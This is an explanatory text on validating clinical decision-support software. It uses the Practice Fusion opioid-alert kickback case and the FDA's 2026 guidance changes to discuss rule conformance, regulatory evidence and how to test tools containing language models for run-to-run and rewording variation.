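The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes an alert about pain. It identifies the sponsor only as "Pharma Co. X", a maker of extended-release opioids. Reuters identified the sponsor as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

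The two companies had first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it. Practice Fusion instead proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of the sponsor's three opioid products. The targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the sponsor. The estimated gain, according to an internal projection, was 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The sponsor agreed to pay about $960,000.

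The sponsor's marketing staff then helped design the alert. At their request, a draft listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change.

The finished product had three alerts. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more. The third called for a follow-up plan if a patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. Its menu of nine options listed opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids, on an equal footing with physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers.

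The CDC had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, about four months before the alerts went live. The CDC preferred treatments other than opioids. It advised clinicians who did start opioids to begin with immediate-release ones, and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. People at both companies read the guideline during development but did not incorporate its recommendations.

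A tester could invent a patient who has never taken opioids and who reports pain scores of 5 and 6 for two separate minor injuries within three months. The test passes if the follow-up alert and its menu both appear, as the design requires. The Justice Department's documents describe no malfunction in the alerts, so the alerts apparently worked as designed. Only a comparison with the CDC guideline would show that the menu offered this patient an unsuitable drug.

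The result also depends on which document the tester checks the system against. The contract between the companies included a federal quality measure, which required a treatment plan after any positive pain assessment. The measure would require a plan for a patient with a single score of 6 and no chronic pain, but the follow-up alert would not appear. Testing against the contract would have exposed this discrepancy, but probably not the problem with opioids, because the measure concerned documenting a plan.

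The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison alone cannot prove that the alerts caused the difference, since clinicians who treat more pain would also see more of the alerts. The documents also give no count of patients harmed. The companies wanted to increase prescriptions and judged the alerts by that goal, so a trial showing a rise in opioid prescriptions would have counted as a success.

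Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* distinguishes the company's admissions about the opioid alert from allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts, which no court has decided. The agreement requires an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before the company uses it. Prosecutors later accused the company of violating the agreement and then resolved those allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

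An independent review of this kind provides evidence for premise 2 that a software test can't provide. A hospital can ask of any tool who wrote its rules, who paid for them, and where they depart from guidelines the sponsor did not choose.

### Whether conformance is necessary

Gárate and colleagues call behaving as specified "a necessary but not sufficient condition for clinical deployment". They acknowledge that a rule-based tool depends entirely on its rules being complete and correct. The pain alerts leave little doubt that behaving as specified is not sufficient.

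Conformance is not necessary for a good result, because a tool that departs from a bad rule can do less harm than one that follows it. Suppose new research shows that class A drugs harm patients with a filtration rate below 45, but rule 3 of the invented tool still sets the cutoff at 30, and a programmer has typed 45 by mistake. For a patient with a rate of 38, a version that follows the rule recommends a harmful drug, and the faulty version abstains. Similarly, if a bug had stopped the pain alert's menu from appearing, fewer patients might have received extended-release opioids.

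But Gárate and colleagues are writing about deployment, which people decide on in advance. Before the research appeared, nobody could have known that the typing mistake would help. If clinicians have reviewed the rules with any care, an accidental departure from them is more likely to do harm than good. Once the owners of the rules learn that 45 is the better limit, they can change rule 3, and the tool will then conform to it.

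Conformance also connects the evidence for premise 2 to the software. A clinician who reviews the rules and a researcher who runs a trial of the drug at rates above 30 are both judging the text of rule 3. Their conclusions apply to the tool only if it does what the text says. Without conformance, a hospital has good support for the written rules but cannot predict what the program will do.

Audits depend on the same connection. After an injury, investigators can combine the patient's data with the rules to work out what the tool should have told the doctor. If the tool doesn't follow its rules, they will reconstruct advice that the doctor never saw. (A log of actual outputs would correct them, but it would not explain why the tool gave that advice.)

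None of this requires a perfect score. The version of the invented tool that applies rule 3 at "30 or below" breaks the rule only for patients with a rate of exactly 30. A hospital could reasonably keep using it, with a warning, until the developer repairs it, because switching it off would leave everyone else without advice. So the claim by Gárate and colleagues is too strong if it means complete conformance. A hospital still needs to run conformance tests to find out where the tool departs from its rules, and clinicians need to have judged those departures acceptable.

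### Who is responsible when a tool is wrong

Knowing whether a tool followed its rules helps to identify who made a mistake. If the tool followed them, the people who wrote or approved the rules are responsible for them. If it did not, the error came from the developer, the hospital's settings or the incoming data. Courts may divide the blame differently.

Prictor describes an invented case adapted from a US report. A tool recommends a beta-blocker for patients who have had a heart attack and are not taking one. Its drug database has separate groups for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects. The engineer wrongly assumes that the beta-blocker group includes the drugs with both effects, and nobody tests the alert. A patient who already takes a drug with both effects leaves hospital with a second beta-blocker that the tool recommended, and dies of an overdose three days later.

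One test case, a patient taking a drug with both effects, would have exposed the mistake. Yet Prictor concludes that an Australian court would probably find the clinician in breach of the duty of care. The tool only supports decisions, so the clinician is legally expected to exercise independent judgement. The court would consider how likely such a fault was and how hard it would have been to check the patient's medication record. Evidence that tools often malfunction could count against a clinician who relied on one, because it makes the danger easier to foresee.

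The patient's family could also sue the developer, but they would first have to establish that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, whereas a doctor's duty to a patient is already settled law. The family might also have a claim under Australian consumer law. Prictor thinks it would be hard to hold the developer liable when a confusing screen leads a doctor into error but the software itself has no fault, partly because causation would be difficult to prove.

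This puts much of the legal risk on the person least able to inspect the software. The developer in Prictor's case did not tell clinicians how it had tested the tool or when it had last updated it. If developers published their test cases and known failures, doctors would at least know which advice to check most carefully, although they might also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen an error.

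### If patients do better, why test the rules?

Even if all of this is right, a good trial could still seem to make conformance testing redundant. A randomised trial tests the four premises together, on real patients, and its result includes the effects of errors that no tester would have thought of. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. If fewer patients die when their doctors use a tool, it may seem unimportant whether the tool applies a limit at 29 or at 30.

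A tool can help on average and still have a fault that is easy to repair. Prictor describes a tool at Korea's largest acute care hospital that warned about or blocked dangerous orders for high-risk drugs. Orders above the maximum dose became less common, so a study of that outcome would have favoured the tool. But nine such orders still got through during the study period. The researchers re-examined the program and found an error, and after correcting it they found no more such orders. Before the correction, a doctor whose order triggered no warning could have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

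A trial also provides little evidence about rules that rarely apply or about later versions of the tool. Later versions raise the same concern as new batches of a drug. Even after a trial has shown that a drug works, the manufacturer tests each batch against a chemical specification, because the trial's result applies only to pills with the same contents.

A large trial alone comes closest to being enough when a tool has a few rules that all apply often and that nobody plans to change, because the trial would exercise every rule many times. Even then, a conformance test costs very little compared with the trial, and running it first can avoid years of studying a version with a bug. If the trial finds no benefit, the test results also help researchers tell whether the cause was a software error or the advice itself.

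### If the guideline is proven, why study patients?

The opposite argument is that if trials have already shown that a drug saves lives in a certain group of patients, and a tool recommends it for exactly that group, another trial would seem to repeat that work. It would also delay a useful tool and deny it to the comparison group, and the developer would need another trial after each guideline update. Vaccine forecasting is probably the best example. Once a committee has settled the schedule, developers don't need to count measles cases to know that an engine should add 28 days correctly.

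This argument provides some evidence for premises 1 and 2 but assumes premises 3 and 4. In a treatment trial, researchers check that patients have the disease and make sure they are offered the drug. A decision-support tool finds its patients through codes in a record, and even its proven recommendations can help only if a busy clinician follows them. Health workers in the Cambodian trial, for example, often disregarded their fever tool.

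Treatments can also be called proven when they are not. Tight glucose control in intensive care seemed proven until a larger trial found more deaths with it. The kidney alert trial is a weaker objection than it may appear, because the alert had no proven treatment to prompt, so a defender of this argument would not have expected a benefit.

When good trials have already linked a treatment to better health, researchers may only need to show that more of the right patients receive it when clinicians use the tool. Such a study can be smaller and faster than one that counts deaths, because changes in prescribing are usually larger than changes in mortality. If the evidence for the treatment is weak, or the tool's patients differ from those in the trials, researchers also need to measure patients' health.

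### How regulators divide the evidence

Regulators have their own version of the four premises. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, set out three kinds of evidence in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), known as N41. The European Union's equivalent is *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), from the MDCG, a group that represents all the member states. Neither document is legally binding.

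| International name | European name | What it asks | Premises it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Valid clinical association, or scientific validity | Does good evidence link the output to the patient's condition? | Part of 2 |
| Analytical validation | Technical or analytical performance | Does the software process its input correctly, and does its specification fit users' needs? | 1 and part of 2 |
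| Clinical validation | Clinical performance | Does using the output achieve its purpose in the intended patients? | 2, 3 and 4 together |

Analytical validation is the category closest to conformance testing, but it is broader. IMDRF uses the term for checking both that the software meets its specification and that the specification conforms to "user needs and intended uses". A developer who reports a successful analytical validation may have tested the software against its rules, asked experts about the rules, or both, and readers can tell which only by looking at what the developer compared. The developers of the diabetes tool Exandra used the term for a study in which outside doctors judged its advice.

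In one of MDCG's examples, an app uses a phone's motion sensor and microphone to rate sleep quality and to predict whether a patient with sleep apnoea will benefit from a machine that keeps the airway open. Research links sleep quality to general well-being, but it has not established that sleep quality predicts success with the machine. The developer can therefore show that the app calculates its score reliably and still have no basis for the prediction. MDCG would have the developer test the prediction on data from earlier patients.

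IMDRF and MDCG both partly accept the argument that proven advice needs no new outcome study. IMDRF considers clinical validation necessary for all such software, but lets developers rely on existing studies of the same use, or of a different use if they can justify the comparison. In the European Union, a manufacturer can sometimes rely on non-clinical tests alone, but it must justify this from its risk analysis and still write a clinical evaluation. MDCG also tells manufacturers to consider revalidating clinical performance with each new release, and to record their reasons if they don't.

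The amount of evidence should rise with the risk. IMDRF sorts software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output guides care. The highest category includes software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition, and the lowest includes software that only informs care for a non-serious one. Two tools with the same fault in a rule could therefore need quite different amounts of testing.

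### The FDA's changes in January 2026

The FDA adopted N41 as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew that guidance in January 2026. Of two law firm publications on the withdrawal, Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) dates it to 6 January and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) dates it to 7 January.

The withdrawal had a limited effect. According to its preface, FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) did not change what the agency expected from developers or give recommendations for specific regulatory situations. The international document still exists, and the European guidance draws on it. But US developers no longer have an official statement that their regulator shared that document's principles.

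The other change concerns which tools the FDA regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Tools that advise patients or their carers do not qualify.

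The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. It still counts as one, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that relying on enforcement discretion lets the agency withdraw the concession later.

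One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will continue to regulate it. The invented antibiotic tool would probably qualify for the concession, because it uses ordinary facts and single test results and could show doctors all five rules.

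The FDA's enforcement also depends on urgency. The agency would not enforce the requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor who has to act immediately has no time to review the reasoning and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation, as Gonzalez and Newberger note. Sheppard Mullin incorrectly describes the discussion as removed.

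Lawyers also differ in emphasis. Sheppard Mullin calls the changes a deregulatory push. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA kept its expanded 2022 recommendations on the information developers should give clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some of the changes but worry that risk scores could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

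### What tools outside the device definition must test

If a tool meets all four conditions, the FDA's device rules require neither a conformance test nor a clinical study. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the tool, what its clinical studies found and what quality of data it needs. It also recommends that the tool alert the clinician when an expected input is missing or corrupted. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may choose another way to let clinicians review the advice.

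For a tool based on a guideline, the evidence can come from the guideline. In an FDA example, software lists treatments for patients with kidney failure. The developer identifies the guidelines, which describe the clinical studies behind them, and the output shows how the patient matches the criteria. A clinician can use this information to judge premise 2 and parts of premise 3. It helps little with premise 1, because seeing the right guideline doesn't prove that the software will apply it correctly to the next patient.

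The exclusion also depends heavily on premise 4. The legal criterion is whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the advice independently, not whether they actually do. Doctors who click through dozens of alerts a day may never open the explanation, but the FDA says only that some developers may need to test independent review with users.

An alert like Practice Fusion's could fall outside the device definition, because the FDA includes a list of treatment options for a clinician among the outputs it accepts from non-device software. The developer would still have to let clinicians review the basis for the list. The FDA's guidance does not cover the labelling rules for software that a drug company distributes or sponsors.

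Other laws still apply. Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under a law against kickbacks, and injured patients can sue for negligence. These laws are mostly used after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify which tests a developer should run. A hospital that buys an unregulated tool therefore needs to ask for the specification, the test cases and the list of known failures before installing it, and then run its own tests in the live record system.

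## Conformance testing when a language model is part of the tool

A hospital can run each test case for a rule-based tool once, because the tool always gives the same output for the same input. One run is not enough if part of the tool is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. The model might extract facts from the patient's record, apply the guideline to those facts, write the advice, or do all three.

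Suppose a hospital adds a language model to the invented antibiotic tool to fill in its three fields for doctors. The model reads a note such as "not pregnant, filtration rate 85, bad reaction to class A in 2019". The five rules still have 36 combinations of inputs, but nobody can list every note a doctor might write. The model may also fill in the fields differently when it reads the same note twice. A tester can still write a note and decide in advance how the tool should behave, but has to run the note several times and in several wordings.

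### Why one run is not enough

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs can differ. It tested agents, which are language models that can take actions, in this case looking up records and placing orders in a simulated health record system. Each agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times, with the same input each time. The models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

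When its output was set to be fairly random, the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it changed the clinical content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose.

The usual pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden about half of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs got the same verdict, nearly always a fail. The agents were weak, passing only 18% to 31% of runs depending on the model and setting. No task passed on every run while the content of the order changed, so although the study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, it does not show that strong agents' successful orders vary between runs.

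Stronger models also vary from run to run, even when their totals barely change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patients' records. The standard deviation of the average score was at most 0.4 points, but two runs typically got different scores on 8% to 20% of the questions, depending on the set-up. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two runs of GPT-5.4 selected 493 and 509 of 1,131 articles for a literature review, but disagreed about 94 articles.

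Developers can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested gave identical text every time, as long as the computer handled one request at a time. When it also handled other requests, as a hospital's server would, four of 12 combinations of model, setting and prompt gave more than one answer in 20 runs, because processing requests together changes how the computer rounds its calculations. Even at a temperature of zero, then, a conformance test needs repeated runs on the system the hospital will use.

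### Concordance over repeated runs

The basic concordance score counts matching cases in a single pass. With repeated runs, a tester can calculate two scores:

mean concordance = runs in which the output matches the expected behaviour ÷ all runs

every-run concordance = cases in which every run matches ÷ all cases

Suppose a tester writes one note for each of the 36 patients and runs each note five times. Tool P gets the same four patients wrong in the same way on every run. Tool Q gets 20 patients wrong, on one run each.

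| Measure | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean concordance | 160/180 (89%) | 160/180 (89%) |
| Every-run concordance | 32/36 (89%) | 16/36 (44%) |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0% | 22% |

Tool Q's faults are harder to repair because a developer who reruns a failed case will usually see it pass, and may wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs of the same case that give different outputs. It helps when studies use different numbers of runs, because every-run concordance tends to fall as a tester adds runs and pairwise disagreement does not. For example, a tool with a 98% chance of being right on each run will get all five runs of a case right 90% of the time, but all 20 runs only 67% of the time. However, pairwise disagreement measures only consistency, so tool P gets a perfect 0% despite its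 four errors.

Five runs will also miss most rare errors. If the tool gets a note wrong on 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that five runs will all be right. A team would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error, or 10,800 runs for all 36 notes. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, put the cost of diagnosing one emergency patient at $0.0024 with their own system and $0.146 with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5. At those prices, 10,800 runs would cost about $26 or $1,600. A team could afford 300 runs per note at least for the cases where an error would be most dangerous.

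The tester also has to decide which differences count. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated two referrals with the same procedure code as clinically the same, although one had the label "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other "Orthopedic surgery referral". By this standard, Llama's orders with the less random setting did not differ on any of the 21 tasks. They would have differed on 10 if labels had counted as clinical content.

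If the tool writes free text, testers often use another language model to grade it, and the grader's verdicts can vary too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model graded the same 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. Some of the apparent variation in a tool could therefore come from its grader. Having the tool also output its recommendation in a fixed format is safer, because an ordinary program can then compare it with the expected one.

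### Rewording the same case

Testers can use metamorphic testing to check how the tool handles other wordings of a note, which repeated runs of the same note do not show. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. The simplest rule in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output.

For a patient allergic to class A, the tester might write three versions of the note, "allergic to class A", "class A: anaphylaxis in 2019" and "never give class A, severe allergic reaction". If the other details are the same and call for a drug, all three should lead to class B. Concordance over reworded versions is the share of patients for whom every version gives the expected output. If the tester runs each version five times, all 15 runs must give the expected output for the patient to count.

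Rewording a note can accidentally change the facts. "Class A upset her stomach" describes a side effect, not an allergy, so it does not belong among the rewordings of an allergy note. A clinician should therefore check that all the versions mean the same thing before testing. The tester also needs notes that look similar but should produce a different output, such as "mother allergic to class A". Without them, a model that records an allergy whenever a note mentions class A could pass the test on every version.

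Bao and colleagues tested their system, Decision2Care, with 14 variations of its input, which reworded its questions, reordered the options or reformatted the patient's record. Its diagnostic accuracy on 546 emergency admissions changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. This is encouraging, but some patients' diagnoses may have become wrong while others became right, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

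Decision2Care also offers a way to find unstable cases. Its model, Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and fixed rules act on the probabilities, for example by ordering a test when the probability is at least 0.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran Jev five times on the same grading questions. On one test set, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A tester could therefore concentrate repeated runs on cases near the threshold, much as boundary testing does for filtration rates.

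### When more than one answer is acceptable

In complicated cancer care, two runs of the same tool can recommend different treatments and both be reasonable. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to specify expected behaviour for such cases. Twenty chief physicians from 15 institutions developed 240 rules for 40 patients, six for each. Each rule includes a clinical requirement, the conditions under which it applies, and the acceptable, prohibited and fallback actions.

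One patient in the study was a 68-year-old whose lung cancer might have returned after surgery. The patient also had interstitial lung disease, which inflames or scars the lungs, and needed continuous oxygen. A rule for this patient is easy to imagine and could be worded in many ways.

In an invented example, a rule allows limited radiotherapy once a biopsy has confirmed the cancer and tests have shown that the lungs can tolerate treatment. It prohibits intensive radiotherapy before those tests, and its fallback is supportive care. Two plans that run the tests in different orders could both follow this rule, but a plan to start intensive radiotherapy immediately would break it.

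The physicians first worked independently, and then three or four of them reviewed each case. In a third round, three experts settled 116 unresolved items by majority vote. Where more than one strategy had a clinical basis, the panel could record the disagreement as reasonable. In the final set, 139 rules describe acceptable actions and 101 describe actions that are acceptable only under stated conditions. A plan gets no points for a conditional action if it leaves out the condition.

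A plan earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each rule that applies, and the score combines them:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

Five of a patient's six rules have a weight of 3, and the sixth, on reassessment, has a weight of 2. A plan that earns no points on safety and full points on everything else therefore scores 100 × 28/34, or about 82. Wang and colleagues also report a stricter measure with nine requirements, which a plan passes only if it meets every requirement that applies.

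Plans by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53 to 74 on average, depending on the model and the grader, while the team's own system scored 95 to 98. Some team members work for the company that makes it, and the team had already used all the cases in development or evaluation.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Language models graded the plans, and the researchers tested the grading by deleting required content from 36 texts. The score fell for 20, rose for 15 and stayed the same for one. The rules look like a good way to specify behaviour when several answers are acceptable, but a conformance score should fall reliably when someone removes content the rules require.

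### MedDEx: leaving the guideline to fixed rules

Developers can also limit variation by giving the model less to do. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, which plans treatment in three steps. First, a model extracts facts from the patient's record and enters them in a form with a fixed set of values for each item. Ordinary code then calculates anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and follows the guideline's decision tree to a treatment path. This step always gives the same path for the same facts. Finally, the model writes the answer using the guideline text for that path.

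For example, one record describes a patient who has had a 1.8-centimetre lung tumour removed. One nearby lymph node contains cancer, and the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The model extracts these facts, and the code calculates the stage and selects treatment after surgery. The model then recommends at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's clinician did. Another system missed the cancerous lymph node and got the stage wrong.

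Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with six methods in which the model applied the guideline itself. Some of those methods had several copies of the model discuss the case. Within each comparison, every method used the same model and the same guideline information:

| Model | Test set | Best method without fixed rules | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP | 83.7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE | 69.4% | 69.7% |
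| Llama-3.1-8B | MEGA-CDP | 75.0% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedGUIDE | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The MEGA-CDP figures measure how often the system's conclusion agreed with the guideline's. On MedGUIDE, which uses multiple-choice questions, MedDEx was ahead by less than half a point. Lu and colleagues explain that several options can remain after the rules have run, so the model still has to choose among them.

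The large gain on MEGA-CDP needs some care. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, created that test set by having GPT-5.2 turn guidelines into decision trees and write an invented patient for each path. Lu and colleagues built MedDEx's rules from the same trees, so the 96.3% shows how well MedDEx follows the trees, and says less about how well it follows the original guidelines. (In a check of material from 500 guidelines, fewer than 1% of the invented patients had problems.)

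### Whether larger models still need the rules

Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They used two much stronger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rule code, but did not test how well those models apply a guideline themselves.

Chen and colleagues, who built MEGA-CDP, tested larger models on it. Given the guideline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 63.1% and Qwen3-8B in 60.9%. Larger models did not always do much better. These figures are not comparable with the 96.3% from the MedDEx study, which used a different score.

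*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models released up to April 2026. All nine failed to give the expected answer on the same 35.7% of 1,586 decisions from cancer guidelines. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were three to five times as likely as the other seven to make unsafe commitments, such as choosing a treatment when they should have asked for missing information. The rate of unsafe commitments matters more than the overall score for a tool that must sometimes abstain. But a language model helped create the questions, and a program judged many answers partly by the words they shared with the expected answer, so some of the failures may be errors in the test.

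Newer models can do very well on simpler rules. In an experiment in *PatientFlowSynth*, two GPT-5.6 models received complete search results from patients' charts and the full rules for classifying them. Each model gave the expected label in all 384 of its responses. Fixed rules may therefore add little accuracy when a strong model has a short, clear set of rules. But fixed rules still have the advantage that a tester can check them exhaustively or prove things about them.

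### Whether testing the rules separately is enough

Testers can check the middle step of a system like MedDEx with the same methods they use for any rule-based tool. But a perfect result on that step would not show that the whole system works, because the rules depend on facts the model takes from the patient's record, and the model can misread even an accurate record.

Lu and colleagues kept the rules the same and made their inputs worse, so both versions of the system would get the same score on a test of the rules alone. On real lung cancer records, the full system, which gave the rules structured facts, chose the treatment path implied by the clinician's plan in 67.0% of cases. When the rules instead received a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage, agreement fell to 24.7%.

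Even the full system got the exact stage right for only 26.9% of patients, but many of these errors did not affect the treatment. When the model rather than the code estimated the stage, staging accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, while agreement with the clinician's final plan fell by only 1.3 points. Testing extraction alone would therefore not show how much extraction errors affect treatment.

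The invented antibiotic tool needs three facts. If the model extracts each correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all three will be right for only 86% of patients. Some errors are harmless, such as reading a filtration rate of 85 as 58. Others are dangerous, such as missing an allergy. A tester therefore needs to check each step and then the whole tool:

| What to test | Input | Expected behaviour |
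|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A doctor's note | The facts that clinicians find in the note, including "missing" |
| Rules | Structured facts | The drug class or abstention that the rules require |
| Writing | The output of the rules | Advice that agrees with that output |
| Whole tool | A doctor's note | The right final advice |

Notes that omit a fact are especially important to test. MedDEx fills in default values for some missing facts, and Lu and colleagues did not test a version with stricter checks or abstention. If the antibiotic tool's model entered "not pregnant" whenever a note did not mention pregnancy, it would recreate the blank-field fault even though rule 1 was correct. The model can also make errors in the writing step, for example by adding that the doctor could consider class A when the rules require abstention.

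Separate results also show developers what to repair. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from guidelines and uses logic to find conflicts between them. Extraction had a 20% error rate, but the system scored 0.86 out of 1 at finding conflicts, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5. Its developers would probably gain most from improving extraction.

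### Errors that cancel out

A test of the whole tool can also mislead, because one error can hide another. *PatientFlowSynth* asks agents whether a patient's chart supports a claim, refutes it, contains conflicting evidence or lacks enough evidence. Many tasks first require the agent to find a particular completed visit. The record format labels such visits "finished", so an agent that searches for "completed" may not find them.

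The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna 3,600 tasks with and without a note explaining this label. The note raised the share of fully correct responses, which also needed the right citations and searches, from 40.7% to 51.3%. But when the chart lacked enough evidence for the main claim, the note lowered the share of correct labels from 49.2% to 29.3%.

The agent found the right visit in all 900 of these cases with the note, but in only 661 without it. An agent that cannot find the visit may answer "insufficient evidence" and be right by luck. If it finds the visit, it has to interpret the records and may get them wrong. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where the agent found the visit only with the note. This shows why testers should score searching and interpretation separately, although it does not prove that finding the visit caused the errors.

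The test cases can also contain hidden errors. *PatientFlowSynth* planted faults in some groups of matched charts, for example by rewording a question that all the charts in a group should share. It then recalculated each task's expected answer as a check, and all 1,536 versions passed, because a task with a changed question can still have a correct answer. Comparing the charts within each group caught all 192 faulty groups and accepted all 192 sound ones. Testers who write several versions of a doctor's note need a similar check, or they may attribute a changed output to the wrong difference between the notes.

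Two clinicians also independently labelled 24 of the *PatientFlowSynth* cases. One agreed with 22 of the expected labels and the other with all 24. The researchers conclude that this supports the rules they tested but does not establish the clinical validity of the whole set. In an earlier review, when one record in a chart listed a vaccine as given and another listed it as not given, the rules required the label "conflicting evidence", but the two clinicians in that review disagreed about whether this was a conflict. An agent could follow the rule every time and still give an answer that one of them would reject.
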